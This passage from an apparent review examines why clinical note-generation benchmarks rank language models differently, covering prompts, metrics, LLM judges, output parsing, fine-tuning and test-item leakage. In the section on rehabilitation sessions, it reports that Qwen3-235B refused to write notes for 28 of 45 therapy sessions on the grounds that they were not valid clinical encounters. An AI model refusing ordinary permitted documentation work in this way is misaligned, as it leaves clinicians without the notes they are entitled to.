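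How Faisal combines the datasets also affects the ranking. The study gives each dataset equal weight to keep OMI Health from dominating the average, so one PriMock57 note counts as much as 25 OMI Health notes. With both features on and Gemma-4-E4B as judge, this weighting puts GPT-5.4 last at 4.16, behind Gemma-4-E4B at 4.54. If every note counts equally, GPT-5.4 ranks second at 4.33, just ahead of Gemma-4-E4B at 4.30. A clinic would do better to look at the separate results and give most weight to the dataset that resembles its own visits.

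### Rehabilitation sessions and role-played visits

Private recordings can show whether rankings from public benchmarks carry over to real care. Hossain and colleagues ran several models on the 45 rehabilitation sessions in their Pitt-Bench benchmark and on 40 visits from ACI-Bench. They measured the percentage of the reference note's content that also appeared in the generated note, counting medical terms for concept recall and individual statements for claim recall.

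They used two prompts. They wrote one for therapy sessions, where notes describe how well a patient can function, and took the other from KOSMOS, an earlier project on ACI-Bench. The KOSMOS prompt included two complete ACI-Bench visits with their notes. The table shows the models with results for both prompts on both benchmarks.

| System | Concept recall, Pitt-Bench | Concept recall, ACI-Bench | Claim recall, Pitt-Bench | Claim recall, ACI-Bench |
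|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, therapy prompt | 37.6 | 58.4 | 27.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, therapy prompt | 45.7 | 60.4 | 38.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, KOSMOS prompt | 24.8 | 66.2 | 20.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, KOSMOS prompt | 34.9 | 68.1 | 26.8 | 83.5 |

Qwen3-235B beat Qwen2.5-72B in every comparison. A third, smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, came last on both benchmarks with the KOSMOS prompt. The models therefore ranked in the same order on real therapy sessions and acted doctor's visits. Such agreement is fairly easy to reach, because the three models come from one developer and differ greatly in size.

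The therapy prompt scored 11 to 13 points higher on concept recall on Pitt-Bench, but the KOSMOS prompt scored about 8 points higher on ACI-Bench. The ranking also reversed on claim recall, though the KOSMOS prompt's lead on ACI-Bench was only 0.6 points for Qwen3-235B and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-72B. With only 40 visits, leads that small could be due to chance.

This matters because products combine a model with a prompt. On ACI-Bench, the weaker model with the KOSMOS prompt had higher concept recall than the stronger model with the therapy prompt, 66.2 against 60.4. On Pitt-Bench, the order reversed, with scores of 24.8 and 45.7. Across all four systems, rho between the benchmarks is −0.6 for concept recall and 0 for claim recall, even though the two models ranked in the same order on both benchmarks under each prompt.

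With the original KOSMOS prompt, Qwen3-235B refused to write notes for 28 of the 45 therapy sessions on the grounds that they were not valid clinical encounters. Tests on ACI-Bench alone would not have revealed this problem. Hossain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt that named the setting and told the model not to refuse, and the table reports scores from the revised prompt.

The revision step, in which models added missing facts to their drafts, had more consistent effects across the two benchmarks than the choice of prompt did. After revision, concept recall rose in every condition, by 2.2 to 5.6 points on Pitt-Bench and by 2.2 to 5.0 points on ACI-Bench. However, recall cannot fall much when a revision only adds text.

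The models recovered far less of the reference notes on Pitt-Bench, partly because therapists write down things that nobody says aloud. Even among the Pitt-Bench claims that the transcript supported, Qwen3-235B recovered 64% with the therapy prompt, compared with 83% of all claims on ACI-Bench. Selecting the right facts from a long therapy session therefore also seems harder, and a benchmark of acted visits would understate that difficulty.

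### Three thousand primary-care visits

*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, tested whether a system could improve a note by asking the doctor short questions about what was missing. It used ACI-Bench, PriMock57 and a much larger private sample of 3,000 recorded primary-care visits to US hospitals. A language model with access to the reference facts played the doctor.

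All the systems used Claude Opus 4.6. Two used short published prompts, one from the ACI-Bench paper and one from the MEDIQA-Chat organizers. The rest used the researchers' own prompt and could ask either no questions or up to one, three or five. The scores are the percentage of facts in the reference note that also appeared in the generated note.

| System | Real visits | ACI-Bench | PriMock57 |
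|---|---|---|---|
| ACI-Bench prompt | 44.2 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| MEDIQA-Chat prompt | 45.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| New prompt, no questions | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.1 |
| Up to one question | 48.2 | 87.3 | 83.9 |
| Up to three questions | 48.7 | 87.4 | 83.9 |
| Up to five questions | 48.8 | 87.4 | 83.9 |

Apart from ties, the systems rank in the same order on every benchmark. Unlike the prompts that Hossain and colleagues compared, the three prompts here contained no sample notes from any of the benchmarks, which may be why their order stayed the same. The agreement among the last four rows is less informative, because the simulated doctor could see the right answers, so asking more questions was almost certain to help. The study also used only one model, so it cannot show whether different models would rank in the same order across benchmarks.

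The size of the benefit varied between datasets. Five questions raised the score by 1.9 points on real visits, 0.8 on PriMock57 and 0.1 on ACI-Bench. The original ACI-Bench transcripts leave so little to ask about that a hospital relying on them would conclude the questions were useless. Cohen and colleagues tried to make the public conversations more realistic by damaging them, for example by replacing a drug's name and dose with "same as last time". On the damaged ACI-Bench transcripts, five questions added 6.3 points, more than three times the benefit on real visits.

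Scores on the real visits were only about half as high as on ACI-Bench. Cohen and colleagues had a language model classify the facts missing from drafts of the real notes. About a third were only in the patient's medical record, and another third were examination findings or vital signs that nobody had said aloud. Only 15% were in the transcript but left out by the model, and speech-recognition errors accounted for less than 1%. The lower scores therefore do not mean that the model was half as good at writing notes from the real visits.

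These shares allow a rough estimate of how many of the available facts the model recovered. With the MEDIQA-Chat prompt, it missed 54.1% of the reference facts and recovered 45.9%. About 15% of the missing facts, or 8% of all reference facts, were available in the conversation. The model therefore recovered about 85% of the available facts (45.9 out of 54 percentage points), close to its 86.7% on ACI-Bench. The figure drops to 74% if facts that the conversation only implied, put in lay terms or garbled also count as available. Either way, unspoken information accounts for most of the difference between the real visits and ACI-Bench.

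Reference facts that are missing from the transcript also narrow the gaps between models' scores. If two models differed by 10 percentage points on facts in the transcript, and only 54% of the reference facts were in it, their overall scores would differ by about 5 points. A clinic comparing models on its own notes would then need more visits to tell them apart, unless it first excluded facts that weren't in the transcript.

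## How scoring and output handling change the ranking

In the MEDIQA-Chat contest, changing the scoring rule on ACI-Bench reordered the teams about as much as changing benchmarks did. Software usually prepares a model's output before scoring it, for example by removing headings or searching for an answer on the last line. Changing either the preparation or the scoring can change which model ranks first, even when the models' text stays the same.

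### What each kind of metric rewards

In the earlier example of the man with stomach pain, the reference note might cover only three points from his visit. The table compares such a note with two generated notes.

| Note | Text | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Patient denies black stools. Stop ibuprofen. Start omeprazole 20 mg daily for 4 weeks. | – | – |
| Faithful | No melena. Discontinue ibuprofen. Omeprazole 20 mg every morning for four weeks. | 0.46 | 0.17 |
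| Wrong | Patient reports black stools. Continue ibuprofen. Start omeprazole 20 mg daily for 4 weeks. | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The faithful note shares six words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 6 / (12 + 14) = 0.46. The wrong note shares 12 words and scores 2 × 12 / (14 + 14) = 0.86. ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, widens the gap. Yet the wrong note reverses two facts, and a doctor who relied on it might investigate a bleed the patient does not have and leave him on the drug that is probably causing his pain.

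BERTScore reduces the penalty for different wording. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. The software then matches each token in the generated note with the most similar token in the reference:

precision = average, over the note's tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

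Recall works the same way but starts from the reference's tokens, and the usual final score combines the two. The faithful note would gain, since "discontinue" is close to "stop". But "reports" and "denies" appear in very similar contexts, so the wrong note would probably lose little. *Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) describes metrics of this type as insensitive to factual errors.

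How closely a metric matches human judgments of factual accuracy also depends on the benchmark. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (2023), Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues had annotators with medical backgrounds list the facts in generated notes and count how many were correct, invented or missing. They combined the counts into a factual score for each note and correlated it with 21 automatic metrics. The table shows five of these metrics.

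| Metric | MTS-Dialog (400 notes) | Long clinic notes (54 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, combined score | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| ROUGE-1, precision only | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore, combined score | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore, recall only | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| BLEURT | 0.47 | 0.71 |

All five tracked the factual score less closely on MTS-Dialog. The generated notes there averaged 15 words, and the references 36. A note that short can consist entirely of words from the reference and still omit most of its facts, which may be why precision had no relation to the factual score.

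A metric that tracks factual accuracy imperfectly could lower the agreement between two benchmarks even if both use it. If ROUGE-1 correlates 0.40 with factual accuracy on one benchmark and 0.78 on the other, and the two sets of scores have nothing else in common, they would correlate only 0.40 × 0.78 = 0.31 with each other, even if every model was equally accurate on both. The true effect is probably smaller, because 0.40 and 0.78 are correlations across individual notes, and averaging a model's scores over many notes removes some of the error.

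Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that word-overlap metrics did well on the private clinic notes partly because a summarization model had drafted the reference notes. ACI-Bench's reference notes also began as automatic drafts, so ROUGE, a word-overlap metric, may look more trustworthy there than it would with notes that doctors wrote from scratch.

Clinicians can judge the facts directly, but their rankings can depend on what they measure. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) compared 18 metrics with the time clinicians needed to correct a note and the numbers of incorrect statements and omissions they found. A long note may omit very little but take longer to correct, so its author could rank high on one measure and low on another. Human ratings are also noisy. In Ben Abacha and colleagues' study, the average correlation between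 annotators' counts was only 0.67.

### Cross-examining the note and the conversation

*MEDIC* grades notes without a reference note by checking whether the note and the conversation give the same answers to the same questions. Earlier metrics of this kind had mixed results on clinical text. *Improving Clinical Note Generation from Complex Doctor-Patient Conversation* (2024) used one, QuestEval, on the grounds that it agreed better with human ratings than ROUGE did. Ben Abacha and colleagues had dropped question-based metrics after early tests because tools built for news articles worked poorly on clinical questions.

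In *MEDIC*'s version, a general-purpose language model does all the work. It first reads the conversation and writes questions to which the answer is "yes", such as "Did the doctor prescribe omeprazole?" Separately, it does the same for the note. It then answers the conversation's questions using only the note, and the note's questions using only the conversation. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Three scores follow:

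coverage = 100 − percentage of the conversation's questions that get "I don't know" from the note

conformity = 100 − percentage of the conversation's questions that get "no" from the note

consistency = 100 − percentage of the note's questions that get "I don't know" from the conversation

Low coverage points to omissions, low conformity to contradictions, and low consistency to invented material.

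For the man with stomach pain, the conversation might produce four questions: whether he denied black stools, whether the doctor told him to stop ibuprofen, whether the omeprazole dose was 20 mg, and whether the course was four weeks. The faithful note gives four "yes" answers and scores 100 on coverage and conformity. The wrong note gives two "no" answers, so its conformity is 50. Cross-examination therefore ranks the faithful note above the wrong one, the reverse of ROUGE's ranking.

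The wrong note still gets full marks for consistency because the formula deducts points only for "I don't know" answers, and the answer to "Does the patient report black stools?" based on the conversation is "no". A note therefore loses points for a false statement only if a question generated from the conversation covers the same fact. Raha and colleagues, from the *MEDIC* team, recommend ten questions per text, which would leave many facts from a full visit unchecked.

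They chose ten questions as a compromise between cost and stability. In ten runs on human translations from English into Japanese, the variance of the coverage score was 26 with five questions, 10 with ten and 8 with twenty. They also tested the restriction to "yes" questions. When the model answered its own questions again from the same text, 99.4% of the "yes" questions kept their answer. Without the restriction, only 22% of the questions meant to be unanswerable kept theirs.

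Cross-examination favors long notes. A copy of the whole transcript would score close to 100 on all three measures, since both texts would contain the same facts. *MEDIC* has a fourth score for conciseness but leaves it out for clinical notes, on the grounds that they need not be concise. Extra length lowers a ROUGE score. Cross-examination could therefore easily rank a model that writes everything down above one that selects as a doctor would, and ROUGE could reverse that order.

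This may help explain *MEDIC*'s finding on ACI-Bench, where the cross-examination scores had "negligible" rank correlations with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The paper takes this as a sign that the older metrics miss factual correctness. But those metrics compare a note with a reference that leaves out much of the conversation, so they also measure whether the model selected the same facts as the reference writer. In translation, where the output should convey everything in the source, Raha and colleagues found that coverage and consistency did correlate fairly well with BERTScore.

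Narrow gaps between models could also have lowered the correlations. In Raha and colleagues' test on ACI-Bench, the best coverage was 97.3 and the best consistency was 95.8, which leaves little room for higher scores. If *MEDIC*'s correlations were calculated across its 14 models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.53 to 0.53.

The low correlations do not show which metric clinicians would agree with. Raha and colleagues checked their method against errors that experts had marked in Japanese translations. It detected 78% of the 852 errors that changed the meaning and 23% of the 2,316 that did not. However, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, both served as judge and decided what counted as a match. *MEDIC* adds a comparison with one clinician, who scored answers to 73 open-ended medical questions, but neither check involved clinical notes.

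The choice of score affects the ranking even within the same method. On ACI-Bench, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest coverage, but Qwen3-4B was better on consistency. The better choice between them depends on whether a clinic is more worried about omissions or invented findings.

### LLM judges compared with hospital experts

An LLM judge can accept different wording and detect a reversed fact, but it may favor texts that doctors would not. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six open models with experts at a German university hospital. Using the same documents, the models and experts rated texts from 1 to 5, chose the better of two texts, and decided whether a passage contained an error. The researchers also tried four ways of prompting the models.

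The table shows how well the experts agreed with one another and how well the judges agreed with the experts. The figures are corrected for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce.

| Documents | Judge's task | Among experts | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of medical reports | Rate from 1 to 5 | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
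| 97 summaries of nursing records | Rate from 1 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Find errors | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries | Choose the better text | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |

Judges did worst at choosing between two texts, which is the method many public rankings of models use. Most judges' ratings were about as accurate as a human's on the nursing summaries, but none of the judges' were on the medical reports. A judge that tests well on one kind of document may still be unreliable on another.

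Pakull and colleagues then calculated how the results would have changed if the best judge for each format had replaced the experts. These judges would have changed 57.2% of the ratings and 41.7% of the winners, and missed 10.2% of the serious errors. The judge that found the most errors missed few, but it also raised many false alarms. The worst judge found only 13% of the errors.

Many of these changes would not affect a ranking of models. The chosen judge rated the report summaries 1.3 points too high for brevity on average, but the order would stay the same if it did so equally for every model. A preference for a certain style is more serious. The experts preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6% of the time and the model-written one 7.4% of the time, while the judge chose the model-written one 33.7% of the time. All six judges shared this lean toward model-written text. They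 also reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two texts.

Only one model wrote the discharge summaries, so the audit does not show how a ranking of several models would change. But if the judges respond to features such as fluent phrasing or extra detail, models that write that way would gain an undeserved advantage.

Using several judges may not solve the problem. *MEDIC* found that three judges ranked models almost identically on open-ended medical questions (rho above 0.98) and concluded that the ranking was robust, but judges with the same bias would also agree. In Pakull and colleagues' audit, a majority vote of three judges did no better than a single judge. Giving the judges the detailed definitions used to train the human raters made their 1-to-5 ratings less accurate, while showing them example ratings helped most of them.

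The documents were in German and came from one hospital, and none was a note written from a conversation. The audit also excluded the strongest commercial models because European hospitals have difficulty sending them patient data. A team that uses an LLM judge for clinic notes would need to compare the judge's assessments with those of its own clinicians.

### Finding the answer in the output

Output handling is easier to study in cybersecurity, where many answers are short codes or names. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Two of these, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, share several tasks. In one, vulnerability scoring, the model reads about a software flaw and writes a standard code for its severity. In another, attacker attribution, it reads a report of an attack and names the group responsible.

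Berriche and colleagues report that the two benchmarks ranked the models with a Kendall's tau of only 0.29 for vulnerability scoring and 0.24 for attribution. They attribute this largely to incompatible scoring rules, and the differences are certainly large:

- **Where the software looks.** In vulnerability scoring, CTI-Bench accepts the last code anywhere in the answer, while AthenaBench reads only the final line. Applied to the same stored CTI-Bench answers, the two rules gave different results in 30% of the cases where at least one found a code. For the model Primus-Merged, the figure was 97%. In one example, it wrote the correct code and then continued with unrelated text.
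- **What happens to unreadable answers.** AthenaBench leaves them out of its average for vulnerability scoring. Counting them as completely wrong lowered the scores of nine models, by a median of 56 points. On another CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 scored 100% because the software could read only two of its 1,000 answers, and both were correct.
- **What counts as correct.** In attribution, CTI-Bench has a lenient score that gives credit for naming a related group, which raised models' results by up to 30 points. AthenaBench gives no such credit.

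The published scores only partly support this explanation. CTI-Bench's strict score agrees less with AthenaBench (tau = 0.13) than its lenient score does (tau = 0.20), which is the opposite of what we would expect if partial credit were the main problem. For vulnerability scoring, the original scores give a tau of about 0.58 once both scales run in the same direction, twice the reported figure. The reported figure may come from a stricter version of the scores.

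Berriche and colleagues also reran the models with the same prompting and grading procedure on every benchmark, as far as the tasks allowed. With nine of the ten models compared on each task, agreement (tau) rose from 0.28 to 0.57 on attribution and fell from 0.54 to 0.42 on vulnerability scoring. With so few models, and only 50 attribution questions in CTI-Bench, chance could account for much of either change. Output handling clearly moved individual models up and down, but standardizing it did not reliably make the benchmarks agree.

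Developers of note benchmarks face similar choices. *Exploring Robustness in Doctor-Patient Conversation Summarization* (2024) removed section headings from both the generated and the reference notes before calculating ROUGE and BERTScore, so a model that had learned a benchmark's headings gained no advantage from them. Developers must also decide how to score empty notes, as they must with unreadable codes. If the software skips empty notes, as it may have done in Arias-Duart and colleagues' study, a model that often returns nothing can still have a good average.

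### Rescoring the same outputs

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, separated the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the test items. They studied GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which AI systems try to make existing software run faster. Eight systems have public results on both, and the correlation between the two official rankings is 0.452 (Spearman's rho). The system based on GPT-5, for example, ranks seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

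GSO's score is the percentage of tasks on which a system's code is correct and at least as fast as an expert's. SWE-fficiency also gives credit for smaller improvements. For each task, it divides the system's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio, SR, and then takes the harmonic mean over all N tasks:

score = N / (sum of 1 / max(SR, 0.001))

A task adds 1 to the sum if the system matches the expert's speedup, 2 if it reaches half of it, and 1,000 if it reaches a thousandth or less. A few very bad results can therefore decide the score. The worst ten of the 498 tasks make up 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum, depending on the system.

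Chen and colleagues kept each system's results on the individual tasks and recalculated the total scores.

| Scoring rule | Rho between benchmarks | Pairs in a different order (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own rule | 0.452 | 9 |
| GSO's rule on both | 0.762 | 6 |
| SWE-fficiency's rule on both | 0.238 | 11 |

The second row uses the same tasks, code and measured speeds as the first. Only the formula for SWE-fficiency differs, so the rise from 0.452 to 0.762 must come from the formula. If the systems had written new code, random variation could also have changed the ranking, and its effect would be hard to separate from the formula's.

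Six pairs of systems remain in a different order when both benchmarks use GSO's rule. The causes could be the tasks, the way each system handles them, or chance. The share of the original disagreement that scoring explains depends on which rule both benchmarks use, because using SWE-fficiency's rule for both lowers rho to 0.238. That rule depends heavily on each system's few worst tasks, and a system that fails badly on a handful of GSO tasks may not do so on SWE-fficiency.

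With only eight systems, the 95% interval around 0.762 runs from 0.12 to 0.95, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. But the formula clearly matters for these eight. Six of them changed rank when Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5, which limited how much any one SWE-fficiency task could lower a system's score.

The choice between an ordinary average and a harmonic mean can also change how models rank on clinical notes. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on each of ten notes, while another scores 0.95 on nine and 0.01 on the tenth. The second model has the higher ordinary average, 0.86 against 0.80, but the lower harmonic mean, 0.09 against 0.80. A clinic whose doctors check every note carefully might prefer the second model, while a clinic more worried about rare but serious failures should choose the first.

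Rescoring could also help explain the disagreement between ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog. Arias-Duart and colleagues applied the same metrics to both benchmarks, so different formulas cannot be the cause. But with the stored notes, researchers could change how the software treats empty, overlong or badly formatted outputs and see whether the two rankings become more similar. They could also have clinicians grade a sample from each benchmark to check whether the metrics track quality equally well on both. Any disagreement that remained under the clinicians' grades would have to come from the conversations, the models' responses to them, or chance.

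## How the models' earlier training changes the ranking

Even with perfect grading, a model has an advantage if it was trained on notes like those in the benchmark. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, compares this to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for a test and a stronger one who came unprepared. A score reflects both ability and preparation, so two benchmarks can rank the same models differently if some are better prepared for one and some for the other.

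Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe how developers include material resembling a benchmark's task in a model's training data. They don't consider this malpractice, as they do training on the test items themselves, but they argue that it may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its ability, which is the same on both benchmarks, and its familiarity with that particular benchmark. If familiarity is unrelated to ability and to familiarity with the other benchmark, then

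correlation = a² / (a² + f²),

where a² is the variance of the models' abilities and f² is the variance of their familiarity with each benchmark. If the models differ as much in familiarity as in ability, the correlation is only 0.5, even though both benchmarks require exactly the same ability. Unlike chance error, this does not shrink when a benchmark adds more conversations of the same kind.

### Giving every model the same preparation

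In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether rankings agree better when all models have the same preparation. They ran 61 open models on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. The models came from six families and had up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

The researchers first tested the models as released. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on a benchmark's training items and tested it on that benchmark's separate test items. Doing this for every combination of model and benchmark produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The table shows the average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau.

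| Comparison | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| All models, two medical benchmarks | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| All models, two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all pairs | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Pythia models, all pairs | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Yi models, all pairs | 0.25 | 0.30 |

On average, two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Differences in the models' earlier training therefore seem to cause a large part of the disagreement between these benchmarks.

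Fine-tuning might have created the agreement by making the models more alike. To check, before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues ranked base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, by how well they predicted text from 2025. This ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so the models were already in largely the same order before fine-tuning. For instruction-trained models, the kind a clinic would use, the average tau was only 0.51.

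The benchmarks' rankings agreed much less for models of similar size. With a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks would put only 64% of model pairs in the same order. The Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while the Yi models all have 6 or 9 billion. This difference probably explains why fine-tuning helped so much more with Pythia. A clinic choosing between similar models can expect an improvement closer to Yi's. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, so it does not prove that the benchmarks measure different abilities.

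After fine-tuning, the medical benchmarks agreed with the general question-answering benchmarks (tau = 0.81) about as closely as they agreed with each other (tau = 0.80), so their higher agreement doesn't show that they measure medical ability in particular. A single factor accounted for 86% of the variance in all scores, up from 70% before fine-tuning, and models trained with more computation scored higher on it. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, fine-tuning improved convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

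Arias-Duart and colleagues' study did not use chat templates, but adding them might not be enough to make ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog agree. Zhang and colleagues tried each instruction-trained model with and without its template and used whichever worked better, and average agreement before fine-tuning was still only 0.52.

Only two of the 24 benchmarks required models to write an answer, and none involved clinical notes, so the results may not carry over to note generation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that base models' multiple-choice scores correlated only weakly with the scores of their instruction-trained versions on HealthBench, an open-ended test of medical advice. However, the instruction training presumably varied between developers, which could partly explain the weak correlation.

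### Later work on equal preparation

Fine-tuning results can depend heavily on the training data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the source.

One proposed method needs only one solved example. The model first trains on this example to learn the expected format. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times and is rewarded for giving its most common answer to each question. This second step doesn't use the correct answers. On GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks with different answer formats, the method raised the rank correlation from 0.58 to 0.91.

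The method also raised scores on a clinical diagnosis benchmark, where MedGemma-3-4B, a small medical model, went from 69.4% to 86%. Since the method supplies almost no medical information, much of the original shortfall probably came from unfamiliarity with the task. Training on the test questions could also have inflated the scores, but when Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions of a mathematics benchmark, the models did about as well on the other half.

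The method would not work directly for clinical notes because it needs answers that match exactly, and two good notes rarely match. It can also reward confident mistakes. When the researchers skipped the solved example on the diagnosis benchmark, one model ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

Developers also have an incentive to prepare their models for particular benchmarks. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) analyze this incentive with game theory in *Leaderboard Incentives*. In their model, a developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of tuning toward the benchmark. They prove that ordinary testing generally has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing how much it tunes, often by tuning just enough to overtake a rival.

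If the organizers first tune every model equally, extra tuning has much less effect. Under certain conditions, no developer finds it worthwhile, and the ranking follows ability. In one example with 3,000 steps of shared tuning, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. However, the proof assumes each model has a single level of ability on the benchmark, so it cannot show whether two note benchmarks require the same ability.

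### One model trained on different notes

The most direct evidence of how training affects scores on a note benchmark comes from Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues, who made MedSynth. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on notes from different sources and tested them on ACI-Bench. The copies were identical before fine-tuning, so any systematic difference between them comes from the added training. The table shows the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between each copy's notes and the reference notes, with and without ACI-Bench's 67 training notes in the fine-tuning data.

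| Other training data | Without ACI-Bench notes | With 67 ACI-Bench notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.48 |
| 10,035 MedSynth notes | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10,035 NoteChat notes | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 57 MedSynth notes | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 57 PriMock57 notes | 0.17 | 0.52 |

The copy trained only on NoteChat, whose notes are summaries of case reports, did not follow the SOAP format. Three LLM judges compared its notes with those of the copy trained only on MedSynth, and a majority preferred the MedSynth copy's notes in 95% of comparisons. The judges' instructions listed the SOAP format as a criterion, so the NoteChat copy's notes could lose even when they were factually correct.

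Adding the 67 ACI-Bench notes to both training sets cut the preference for MedSynth to 60%. These notes made up less than 1% of the training data, so the model probably learned how ACI-Bench notes look from them, rather than much medicine. The researchers saw a similar drop, from 95% to 65%, when they repeated the experiment with another model, Mistral-7B.

The remaining preference may be due to chance. If the judges compared 40 pairs of notes, 60% is 24 wins, and choosing at random would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. When three medical professionals compared 40 pairs, their majority vote favored each copy 20 times.

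The copy trained on PriMock57 scored lowest, although clinicians wrote PriMock57's notes. It probably learned their short, abbreviated style, which lowers word overlap with ACI-Bench's longer notes. It might have outscored the others on PriMock57's consultations, but the study did not test this. The study therefore shows how training can change a ranking on one benchmark, but not how it affects agreement between two.

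MedSynth also had an advantage because GPT-4o imitated ACI-Bench notes when writing it and was one of the three judges. This may account for part of the 95%, but it does not explain why adding 67 notes nearly eliminated the gap.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on two note benchmarks by fine-tuning a set of models on each benchmark's training notes and comparing the rankings before and after. The MEDIQA-Chat contest cannot substitute for this experiment because it mixed fine-tuned and prompted systems. Zhang and colleagues considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training items, far more than ACI-Bench has, but the MedSynth results suggest that fine-tuning on its 67 training notes would still have a large effect.

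### When a clinic uses the model as it comes

A clinic that does not intend to fine-tune a model has good reason to care how well it performs as released. If the model leaves out the plan section because it has seen few SOAP notes, the doctor has to write that section, even if fine-tuning could have taught the model to do it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend testing models as released to judge whether they are ready for use. They also note that some commercial providers do not make fine-tuning easy.

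A model therefore has a real advantage if it is already familiar with the kind of note the clinic wants. Familiarity with ACI-Bench's headings helps only a clinic whose notes have a similar layout.

Clinics can also prepare a model by putting sample notes in the prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, five solved examples in the prompt raised average agreement between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the gain from fine-tuning. A comparison is most relevant to a clinic when every model gets the preparation it will have in practice, whether that is a short instruction, a few sample notes or fine-tuning.

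### Test items in the training data

A model that has seen the test items during training may have memorized the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for memorized items from 20 public benchmarks in four base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer without having been shown either.

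ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the items in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Its copy of one HumanEval item included the original's misspelling of "example". The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
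| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last, but this does not show that it is the weakest model, because it might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. Its score on OpenBookQA fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the items could still earn credit, so it answered about 97% of those correctly. Either it could do the task without remembering the answers, or it had memorized more items than the search detected. New questions would help distinguish these explanations.

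Fine-tuning all the models in the same way would not remove this advantage, because a model that has memorized the test answers would probably retain them. If test items from only one of two benchmarks had leaked into the training data, the two rankings would agree less. If the same models had been trained on both sets of test items, the rankings could agree more for a reason unrelated to ability.

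The search covered no note benchmarks, so its leakage rates cannot be applied to them. ACI-Bench, MTS-Dialog and PriMock57 are public, so models may have trained on their test items, but public access does not prove that any particular model did. MTS-Dialog's reference notes were public before the benchmark existed, so a model may also have trained on the notes without the conversations. Private recordings, such as the 3,000 primary-care visits in Cohen and colleagues' study, are much less likely to have leaked.

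ACI-Bench's reference notes still contain some names and ages that no one mentions in the conversations, and these can help check for leakage. A model that repeatedly supplied the correct ages would almost certainly have seen the notes in training.

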